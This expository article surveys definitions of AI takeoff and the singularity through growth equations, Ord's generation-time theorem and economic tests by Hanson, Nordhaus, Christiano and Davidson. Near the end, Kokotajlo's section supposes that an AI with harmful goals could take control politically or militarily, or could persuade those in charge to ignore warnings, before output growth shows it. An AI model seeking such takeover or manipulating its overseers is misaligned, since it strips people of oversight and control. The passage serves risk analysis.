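| Bostrom's takeoff | Yes, as a takeoff of almost no duration, if the system reaches strong superintelligence | Yes, in all three speed bands |

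## The singularity as growth without limit in finite time

Hutter defines a singularity in the strict mathematical sense as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time". This means that the quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists "infinite progress" as one of nine meanings of the term and adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. This definition is still the most exact of them, because one can calculate whether a given growth equation meets it.

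Such growth does not need a jump. Take a capability score that follows

$$A(t) = \frac{10}{10 - t},$$

with $t$ in years. The score starts at 1 and reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 years, 10 after 9 years and 1,000 after 9.99 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into ten years. At every moment before year 10, the curve is unbroken. It has a finite height and a finite slope, and it skips no level on the way up. At year 10 itself the formula divides by zero and gives no value.

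There is also no jump in AI Impacts' sense, as long as the forecaster extrapolates the curve as a hyperbola. Someone who extended the first year's 11 percent growth as an exponential would expect a score of about 2.8 at year 10, and the actual score would exceed their forecast by more each month.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Models of self-improving AI often start from the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r.$$

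Here $A$ is AI capability, $k$ is a constant, and $r$ describes how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If $r = 0$, there is no feedback and $A$ rises by the same amount every year. If $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, progress speeds up, but $A$ grows only as the square of time. If $r = 1$, growth is exponential. If $r$ is above 1, there is a singularity.

The case $r = 2$ is easy to solve. Dividing both sides by $A^2$ and integrating from the starting value $A_0$ gives

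$$\frac{1}{A_0} - \frac{1}{A} = kt, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A(t) = \frac{A_0}{1 - kA_0t}.$$

With $A_0 = 1$ and $k = 0.1$ per year, this is the curve above, which goes to infinity at year 10. With $r = 1$ and the same numbers, the score is only 2.7 at year 10. It reaches 1,000 after 69 years and a million after 138. The score grows without limit but is finite on every date, so exponential growth has no singularity. A larger $k$ only makes the score reach each level sooner.

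For any $r$ above 1, the critical date is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,k\,A_0^{\,r-1}}.$$

With the same $k$ and $A_0$, an exponent of 3 puts the singularity at year 5, an exponent of 1.1 at year 100, and an exponent of 1.01 at year 1,000. The roboticist Moravec (2003) worked through this family of equations in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, after being surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. The closer the exponent is to 1, the later the singularity comes and the more the curve resembles an exponential. After 20 years, the curve with exponent 1.01 is only 2 percent above the exponential. No measurement of AI capability is precise enough to detect that difference, even though only the curve with exponent 1.01 eventually becomes infinite.

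Ord explains how an exponent above 1 could arise even if research has diminishing returns. A standard economic model of research has the form

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta},$$

where $L$ is the amount of research labor and $\delta$ its productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and $\beta$ is positive, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on $A$ is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. But suppose that AI does all the research, and that $A$ is the efficiency with which it uses its computers. If $C$ is the amount of computing available, the labor supply is $L = CA$, and the equation becomes

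$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

If $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, automation raises the exponent from 0.5 to 1.3. With constant computing power, a singularity occurs whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. However, the amount of AI labor is what goes to infinity, and Ord points out that this is a "labour explosion" and not yet a model of growing intelligence.

### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

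With powers of $A$, growth faster than exponential always leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is not true in general. Let the speed of progress be any function $f(A)$ that stays positive. At level $A$, a small gain $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, so the whole climb to infinity takes

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

A singularity occurs exactly when this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. If $f(A) = A$, with time in years, every tenfold rise takes 2.3 years, so the total is infinite. If $f(A) = A^2$, going from 1 to 10 takes 0.9 years, from 10 to 100 takes 0.09 years, and from 100 to 1,000 takes 0.009 years. Continued without end, these waits add up to one year.

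The function $f(A) = A \log A$ falls between these two. $A takes the same time, about 0.69 years, to go from 10 to 100, from 100 to 10,000, and from 10,000 to 100 million. Because $A$ is squared at regular intervals, it outpaces every exponential, but it never becomes infinite in finite time, since that would take infinitely many of these equal intervals. This growth is called double exponential because the logarithm of $A$ itself grows exponentially.

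Kurzweil prefers an equation of this kind. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book, he models $W$, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, as

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W + W\ln W.$$

The logarithm comes from a comparison with the internet, whose value to each user he thinks rises with the logarithm of the number of users. He mentions that $dW/dt = W^2$ would produce a singularity, but finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. The main text of *The Singularity Is Near* likewise denies that his Singularity reaches infinite levels of anything measurable, so the best-known advocate of the Singularity does not expect one in the strict sense. The book puts the capacity of the universe at about $10^{90}$ calculations per second.

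His argument from finite resources does not favor one equation over the other, though, because a double exponential also passes $10^{90}$ eventually. His data don't show which equation is right either. He reports that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years mid-century, and every year by 2005. If the doubling time kept falling by about a year every half-century, it would reach zero around 2050, as on a hyperbola. If it instead kept shrinking by a roughly constant proportion, as on a double exponential, it would never reach zero.

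### Each round of the loop takes time

These equations all treat feedback as instantaneous, but an AI system has to finish an improvement before that improvement can speed up the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

Suppose each generation takes a year and adds the square of the current score, so that $A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2$. Starting from 1, the score rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the continuous version, $dA/dt = A^2$, the score becomes infinite at the end of the first year, while the stepwise version has only reached 2. The stepwise version never becomes infinite, because only finitely many generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Its doubling time still shrinks toward zero, from about 67 days in the fourth year to 34 days in the fifth. A doubling time that shrinks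 toward zero is therefore a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but is not enough to show that there will be a singularity.

To get a singularity from a stepwise loop, the generation times $T_1, T_2, T_3, \ldots$ have to shrink. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, which are each necessary and together sufficient:

1. The generation times have a finite sum, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
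2. The score eventually passes every finite level if there are enough generations.

Generation times can shrink toward zero without meeting the first condition. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total grows without limit, passing 10 years after about 12,000 generations and 20 years after about 270 million. If they are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, they add up to about 1.64 years. A system that gained one point per generation would then have an infinite score in less than two years.

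Neither condition can compensate for the other. A system whose $n$th generation takes $1/n$ years and multiplies the score, $A$, by $2^A$ never has a singularity. Yet if its score starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then, after less than 2.1 years, to a number with 620 digits. A second system, whose $n$th generation takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$ to the score, has a singularity after about 100.6 years. But if its score starts at zero, it is still below 100 after 63 years. We can therefore know whether growth is singular and still know almost nothing about how capable AI will be at any date people care about.

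Differential equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite only in a narrow range around $A \log A$. Ord argues that such growth becomes the normal case once the loop takes time, because generation times are unlikely to shrink to zero.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The simplest example of shrinking generation times goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's version, computing speed doubles every two years as long as people do the research. Then AI takes over, running on the computers it improves. The first doubling takes two years and makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total is

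$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

At the end of each doubling, the speed lies on the hyperbola $4/(4-t)$, which solves the earlier equation with $r = 2$ and $k = 0.25$. Hutter observes that Moore's law would in a sense predict its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more gradual model, in which the cost of computing halves every four years when only people do the research. A steady budget then buys AI researchers, who join the human ones and speed up the fall in cost. When there are as many AI researchers as human ones, the cost halves every two years. If a year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the starting price, the model reaches infinity after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that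 budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5 years.

Solomonoff did not take these infinities literally. He wrote that in science they usually mean the equations stop being valid as the infinite point approaches. He predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. In his model, the community reaches that size about six weeks before the infinite date, so his forecast depends on the equations holding only until then.

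Suppose that no doubling in the simpler version can take less than a month, perhaps because new chips take time to make. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5 months for 32-fold growth. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later doubling.

| Month | Speed without a floor | Speed with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|
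| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 47.5 | 96 | 64 |
| 48 | Infinite | About 90 |
| 60 | No value | About 370,000 |

The floor removes the singularity, and growth is exponential from month 46.5 onward. That growth is still by a factor of 4,096 a year, which would alarm anyone living through it.

Ord thinks some floor is very likely. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. If everything else stayed the same, the quick loops would soon run out of improvements. Human population has a similar floor. The Slate Star Codex blog essay on accelerating growth, *1960*, notes that even in the Garden of Eden, population cannot do more than double every generation.

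With such a floor, and assuming each generation improves AI by a constant proportion, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. At first, growth is exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times can fall no further, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, growth levels off, perhaps far below the limits of intelligence if training data run out or the system becomes too complex to improve. None of these phases involves a jump or a singularity in the strict sense.

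### Weak and strong singularities

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, the economist Kendiukhov (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong singularity, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. Growth before a weak singularity can follow any upward path, and Kendiukhov notes that it may even be slower than linear.

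His model has both. Machine intelligence starts at 1, human intelligence is fixed at 100, and machine intelligence doubles every 18 months while people do the engineering. It reaches the human level after about 10 years, which is the weak singularity. Machines then take over, and the equation changes from

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 100\,kA \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = kA^2.$$

The strong singularity follows about 2.2 years later. Since $A$ equals 100 at the changeover, both equations give the same speed there. Capability does not jump, and its growth does not suddenly speed up as it does at Bostrom's crossover.

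The strong definition has the advantage of making disputes about thresholds unnecessary, which is partly why Kendiukhov prefers it. In his model, a machine ten times as intelligent as people arrives about eleven weeks before the date when intelligence becomes infinite, and one a hundred times as intelligent arrives eight days before it. Whichever machine counts as "superintelligence", the date of the singularity would be almost the same.

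His further claim that a strong singularity would bring about every other kind is overstated, because his calculation uses processor performance as a proxy for intelligence, and infinitely fast processors would not necessarily surpass people at everything. He also suggests that Good's description of the ultraintelligent machine anticipates the strong definition, but Good wrote only that human intelligence would be left far behind, which does not require machine intelligence to become infinite.

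The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound but remain finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, adopt both terms and list a permanent rise in the growth rate as a separate possibility. Solomonoff's model with a one-month floor belongs in that category, because its growth rate eventually stops rising.

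A Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit, can be surprisingly slow. In one of the models, machines do all the work of producing goods, but technology keeps improving at a steady rate $g$. Ignoring wear and tear, output grows at the rate $g + sA$, where $s$ is the share of output people invest and $A$ is the level of technology. If $g$ is 2 percent a year and $sA$ starts at 5 percent, output grows at 7 percent. Technology takes 35 years to double, so growth reaches 12 percent after 35 years and 22 percent after 70.

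Machines produce a Type II explosion when they take over research as well and the returns to research are strong enough. In another of the models, a Type II explosion can occur even when machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research. This model assumes that cheap machine work can substitute fairly easily for scarce human work. If every task is essential and hard to replace, the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest.

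A singularity in intelligence also need not produce one in output. Suppose developing a drug takes ten hours of thinking and ten hours of laboratory work. Infinitely fast thinking would only cut the total from twenty hours to ten. Aghion and his coauthors point out that machine computation has become about $10^{11}$ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and are limited by thermodynamics. A superintelligence might find ways around some of these obstacles, but it would still be bound by natural laws.

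Aghion and colleagues read Kurzweil as predicting a Type I explosion and Vinge as apparently predicting a Type II. Their reading of Kurzweil matches his own equations, but their reading of Vinge is doubtful, since he kept the word "singularity" while stating explicitly that nothing has to become infinite.

### What measurements can show

Suppose a key measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Models based on $kA^r$ would suggest a hyperbola, since in those models any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. But Ord shows that if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as

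$$A(t) = A_0e^{0.05t^2},$$

with $t$ in months. That means a factor of about 1,300 after one year and about 3 trillion after two, but never infinity. In the economists' terms, this is a Type I explosion.

The blow-up condition depends on the whole path to infinity, so no finite series of measurements can confirm or exclude a singularity without assuming the form of the equation. An upward bend on a logarithmic plot, which Kendiukhov suggests can be a sign that a singularity is approaching, shows only that growth has been faster than exponential. The function $e^{0.05t^2}$ also bends upward, yet it stays finite at every finite time. The generation time would be more useful to watch, and Ord proposes that governments consider requiring AI companies to report theirs.

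A singularity can also result from the choice of measure. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 percent of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by two percentage points a year until it reaches zero after five years. The success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent. Over the same period, the average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 12.5, about 17, 25, 50 and then infinity. Only the second measure has a singularity, which here just means that the system has become perfectly reliable at those tasks.

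Physicists met the same problem with black holes. The first mathematical description of one, in 1916, had a singularity at the event horizon, and it took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates removes it. No choice of coordinates removes the singularity at the center. Ord applies this distinction to AI. Taking the logarithm of a score does not remove a singularity, because if the score rises without limit, so does its logarithm. But the logarithm can stay small until shortly before the singularity. The natural logarithm of the score $10/(10-t)$ also becomes infinite at year 10, yet nine hours earlier it is only about 9. A measure with a maximum, such as Hutter's intelligence score from 0 to 1, can never become infinite.

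This matters for the time horizon used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Ord compares it to a mean time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind at any length, but the model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. We can draw conclusions about intelligence from a strict singularity only if the quantity involved cannot become infinite while important abilities lag behind.

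### If nothing physical becomes infinite

The obvious objection to the strict definition is that growth will never become infinite in a finite time. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent it, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes it will happen. Sandberg complains that some people therefore dismiss the technological singularity altogether, even though some versions of the idea do not require anything infinite.

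Some economists have used the objection to choose between equations. They required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never fall to zero at a finite date in the past. Only exponential growth, where $r = 1$, meets both requirements, because knowledge becomes infinite at a finite future date if $r$ is above 1 and was zero at a finite past date if $r$ is below 1. Sandberg replies that a simplified model does not have to hold for all time.

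He is right, and the objection would otherwise rule out exponential growth too. Even if a civilization expanded at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only as the cube of time. Any process that needs a fixed amount of material for each unit of growth must eventually slow to that pace. Economists still sensibly use exponentials for periods when such limits are far away.

A hyperbolic model can describe an enormous rise even if it holds for only a short period. On the curve $10/(10-t)$, with $t$ in years, the score reaches a million about five minutes before the end of year 10. If progress followed the curve up to that point and then stopped, the model's prediction of an infinite score would be wrong, but it would have accurately described all ten years except the last five minutes.

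In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic model of this kind to nearly 2,000 years of human population estimates. Their equation was close to the case $r = 2$, and it gave an infinite population in late 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. The exact date, November 13, was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, according to a mathematical biologist quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

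The formula worked well for about three decades after its publication and began to fail around 1993, according to a historian whom Gibbs also interviewed. Four years before the critical date, it gave a population of about 45 billion, when there were really about 8 billion people. People had chosen to have fewer children, which the formula did not account for.

This supports the reply that a singular model can be accurate for a long time without being accurate forever, but it counts against another defense. Sandberg and Kendiukhov both quote the physicists Johansen and Sornette, who hold that a singularity in a model foreshadows "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime". Population growth did change, but decades before the critical date and without an abrupt break. A singularity in an equation shows that the equation must fail by a certain date, but not when the failure will begin or whether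 anything dramatic will accompany it.

### What the strict definition captures and leaves out

The strict definition describes feedback in which each gain shortens the wait for the next by enough that all the waits add up to a finite time. A sudden jump in capability neither produces this feedback nor follows from it. If AI became a million times as capable overnight and then never improved again, there would be no singularity in this sense.

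The definition also doesn't cover social outcomes, such as whether people keep control of AI that improves along a hyperbola. That depends on what the AI does and how much of it they can oversee, and the equation describes neither. The equation also doesn't describe a world that settles down afterward, since the formula $10/(10-t)$ gives meaningless negative scores after year 10. Describing a later plateau requires an additional assumption, such as Ord's limits on generation time and capability.

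Much of the danger does not depend on the shape of the growth curve. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and then never speeds it up again. Progress follows the same kind of curve as before, but each year brings a decade's worth of it, and the people responsible for safety have a tenth of the time to respond.

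## Takeoff defined by economic growth

Several definitions of takeoff use world output, the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in a year, instead of measuring the machines themselves. Statisticians already measure output, and using it avoids having to agree on what intelligence is. Most objections to these definitions start from the fact that important changes can happen without affecting the trend in output.

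### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson regards the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution as earlier transitions of the kind that AI might cause. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes economic history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He calls these periods growth modes. His data are the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, with newer population figures for the earliest dates. The version he prefers has three modes:

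| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it came to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next transition brings a similar speed-up, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow by a factor of nearly seven million in a year. Hanson admits that this sounds fantastic, but says a forecast of industrial growth would have sounded just as fantastic to farmers.

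His model also measures how sudden each transition was. It combines the old economy, $x$, and the new one, $y$, as

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}.$$

If $a = 1$, total output is the sum of the old and new economies' outputs. If $a$ is very large, total output is close to the larger of the two, so growth switches abruptly to the new rate when the new economy overtakes the old. If $a$ is a small positive number, each economy helps the other and the transition is gradual. Hanson estimates $a$ at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and at 0.094 for industry. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry improved farming.

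Even an abrupt switch to a faster growth mode changes only the pace of growth, without a jump in output or the technology behind it. The new economy can grow at its own steady rate for a long time before it noticeably affects the total. If a new sector makes up a millionth of the economy and doubles every year while everything else stays the same size, it takes about twenty years to catch up with the rest. In Hanson's example of a future transition, the new mode has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks but raises the growth rate by only 6 percent in 2041, for instance from 5 percent a year to 5.3. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BC and 2040.

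The model fits the past with an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. It fits better partly because it has more adjustable parameters, and Hanson had only 54 data points. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as an open question whether modern growth came from a new mode or from continuous acceleration.

Recent growth counts against the version of the model that Hanson prefers. When two modes contribute equally, its formula makes the growth rate the average of their separate rates. For farming and industry in 2020, that average is about 5.7 percent a year, and the predicted rate has risen slightly since. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027 (Nordqvist, 2026, *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*). Hanson's simpler model,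 which adds up four exponentials, gives the latest mode a doubling time of 15 years, or 4.7 percent a year, which is closer but still too high. With only the data up to 1900, the simpler model would have forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred version would have forecast 22-fold.

The general idea is better supported than any of these numbers. Growth has sped up enormously before, and Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that even someone who trusts no particular model should therefore give some probability to it happening again.

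### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asks what the early stages of such a speed-up would look like in ordinary statistics. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, a rate at which output doubles in 3.8 years.

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labor. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, an input that keeps getting cheaper takes a growing share of total spending. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and the scarce inputs hold back growth however cheap computing becomes.

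When the elasticity stays above 1, capital eventually accounts for nearly all production. This produces a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital whose productivity rises 10 percent a year. Growth stays modest for decades, then reaches extreme rates after about 70 years. Capital ends up with almost all the income, but total income rises so fast that wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80.

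Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in American data, most of which ended in 2014 or 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | When growth might pass 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Weakly positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
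| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Weakly positive | More than 100 years away |
| Official figures are missing rapid productivity growth | Negative | |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. He got the date of 2100 by extending the recent rise in capital's share of income, about half a percentage point a year, until the share reaches 80 percent. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent at about that point. He calls this projection a primitive exercise, and it is a poor way to date a singularity because extending a straight line leaves out any speed-up. The tests can show that no speed-up had begun by 2015, but they are little help in predicting how soon one could begin.

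A group that includes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson has updated the exercise in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. The version of July 1, 2026, follows 12 indicators, three of which come from Nordhaus. It rates two as strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation, four as mild evidence and six, including output growth and productivity growth, as neutral. Its overall verdict is "no decisive evidence".

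The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, mean less than they seem to. The lab compares recent values with the level each indicator's trend had reached in 2010, so an indicator can get a strong rating just by continuing a rise that began long before modern AI. The lab describes both indicators as continuing their historical upward trends.

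The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital relative to output because the ratio could move in either direction. It may rise if companies build up capital before that capital raises output, but it would fall in a real explosion, as each unit of capital produced more and more. Nordhaus's own model supports this decision, since output per unit of capital rises every year in its late stage. The lab's project, formerly called the Takeoff Tracker, used to look for explosive growth driven by AI. It now looks for a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, in a vastly shorter time, with explosive growth as the main example but not the only possible form.

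### Christiano's rule

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed a test based only on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He added that the same should hold on other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

A four-year doubling requires average growth of 18.9 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent. The rule therefore asks whether the world spends a few years at growth rates that are extraordinary but not yet overwhelming. These two paths, which both start with an output of 100, give different answers:

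| Year | Slow: growth | Slow: output | Slow: four-year change | Fast: growth | Fast: output | Fast: four-year change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | | 3% | 103 | |
| 2 | 8% | 111 | | 4% | 107 | |
| 3 | 15% | 128 | | 6% | 114 | |
| 4 | 22% | 156 | ×1.56 | 10% | 125 | ×1.25 |
| 5 | 30% | 203 | ×1.97 | 120% | 275 | ×2.67 |
| 6 | 45% | 294 | ×2.64 | | | |
| 7 | 70% | 500 | ×3.91 | | | |
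| 8 | 110% | 1,050 | ×6.73 | | | |

On the slow path, output doesn't quite double from year 2 through year 5, but it grows 2.64-fold from year 3 through year 6. That interval ends before year 8, the first calendar year in which output doubles. On the fast path, output has grown only 25 percent by the end of year 4, then more than doubles in year 5. It also more than doubles from year 2 through year 5, but that interval doesn't count because it includes the one-year doubling it was supposed to precede.

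Even in a slow takeoff, the economy takes at most eight years to go from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year. Output that becomes infinite in finite time can also count as a slow takeoff. For example, the curve $10/(10-t)$ doubles over the four years from year 2 to year 6, before its first one-year doubling from year 8 to year 9.

Christiano chose economic output because he considered it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. He expected AI that could raise growth to 50 percent a year to arrive before AI that could raise it to 100 percent, probably by years.

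The rule works poorly if output never doubles in a single year. If growth climbs to 30 percent a year and stays there, output nearly triples every four years, which looks like a slow takeoff, but a one-year doubling never follows. If growth instead stays at 3 percent forever, output never doubles within one year or four. Treating every case that isn't slow as fast would classify this steady growth as a fast takeoff. The rule only sorts futures in which growth eventually becomes explosive, and it needs a third category for the rest.

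If takeoff is defined by economic growth, it can be fast or slow whether or not AI capability jumps. A jump could produce a slow takeoff if businesses took ten years to make use of it, and smooth progress in AI can produce a fast one.

### Has output ever taken off fast before?

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the rule to all of economic history, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. It found only two apparent cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, probably without an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000.

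The older case rests on little data. Toward the end of the preceding period, output had taken 15,000 years to grow by \$0.6 billion. Doubling required growth of \$1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace.

The researchers also found a case that nearly failed the condition for a slow takeoff. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. The condition was still met because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth may have been recovery.

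By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, while the start of farming was probably a fast one. Hanson also found that the transition to farming was sharp and the transition to industry was gradual. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies rely largely on DeLong's estimates. DeLong derived the early figures from population, and historians can only guess at the population in 10,000 BC. The safest conclusion is that no fast takeoff has occurred in the past 5,000 years, for which the data are better.

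### How much of the economy AI could run, and how much it does run

Davidson's 2023 measure is the time between AI being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and being able to do 100 percent, with a median estimate of about three years. It uses economic value only to weight the tasks. A task counts once AI is capable of doing it, though companies may take much longer to put AI to use. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of plumbing, which even a very smart AI can't do until someone connects it to a robot body.

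The estimate depends on how much more computing it takes to train the more capable AI. Davidson, who counts better algorithms as extra computing, estimates between 10 and a billion times as much, most likely about 10,000 times. He expected the largest training runs to grow about tenfold each year for a while. At that constant pace, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years, but AI's contribution to research shortens this.

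A rough calculation shows how much AI could speed up progress in AI software. Suppose that 20,000 researchers now double the software's efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If progress becomes a hundred times harder by the time AI can do all cognitive tasks, the next doubling will take 4 million researcher-years. The computers that trained such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it. If each copy does the work of one researcher, the doubling takes about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

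This assumes that 100 million researchers can work side by side without getting in one another's way or waiting for new chips. Davidson's full model includes a penalty for crowding and a parameter for bottlenecks, which works like the power $a$ in Hanson's formula. He sets this parameter to −0.5, and a negative value means that slow tasks hold back fast ones. Researchers at the institute Epoch turned the model from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* into an online tool. In tests reported by Astral Codex Ten, most changes to the inputs moved the date of takeoff but left the sharp acceleration in place, though a set of generally conservative inputs removed it.

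One of Davidson's inputs is out of date. He guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance, and start spending far more on it, in about 2034. Astral Codex Ten called this date much too conservative in 2023. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest American technology firms made \$380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double that. Earlier spending makes the takeoff happen sooner but doesn't necessarily shorten it, because companies that have already raised their budgets have less room to raise them again while AI goes from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent.

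Baumann measures what AI does, using the share of economic activity that autonomous AI accounts for. If that share rises from 1 percent to 50 percent in ten years while the world economy grows 3 percent a year, the transition is large by Baumann's measure but doesn't count under Christiano's rule. It would also matter a good deal to anyone worried about who runs the economy.

AI's share of the economy is hard to measure. Suppose AI takes over bookkeeping and cuts its price by 99 percent. If people then buy twice as much of it, spending on bookkeeping falls by 98 percent, and AI's share of total spending barely rises even though AI does all the bookkeeping. Counting tasks or decisions would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one, as Davidson does using 2022 prices.

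Baumann's alternative to calendar time measures a takeoff by the pace of economic or social change. If the economy changed ten times as fast as it does now, a takeoff of two calendar years would count as twenty years. This measure may be better for judging whether institutions that have sped up along with everything else can cope, but people who still live at the old pace would experience only two years.

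### Can the decisive events come before the growth?

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. AI would bring about both this point and faster growth, each some time after it gained the relevant abilities, and he sees no reason to expect the two to arrive together.

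He gives several reasons why growth might come later. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established companies, which takes years. A political or military takeover can be quicker. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. AI also has to be cheaper than workers before it can take over millions of jobs, but a political faction might find it worth paying a million dollars a day to run a single system. Rival powers might keep their best AI to themselves, so it never reaches the market. And an AI with harmful goals might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade those in charge to keep ignoring the few people warning about it.

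Kokotajlo gives European colonialism as a historical example of conquest that would not have been visible in total world output. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world output did not begin to grow much faster until around 1850.

One reply was that Europe's own figures already looked unusual. Britain's population grew about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 percent between 1700 and 1820. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than the world total and that the example supported his case less than he had thought.

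The rest of his argument holds despite this concession, because it requires only one plausible way for control to be lost before growth rises, and he gives several. He accepts that the decisive events could come years after growth takes off, but they could also come before it, so nobody should treat normal growth as evidence that there is still time to act.

### Why smooth progress in AI can look sudden in GDP

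Another objection is that technology could take off slowly while gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, takes off fast. If AI runs one part of an economy and people run the rest, the AI part may double or triple every year from a tiny base without visibly affecting total output. Once it is about as large as the human part, the total rises suddenly.

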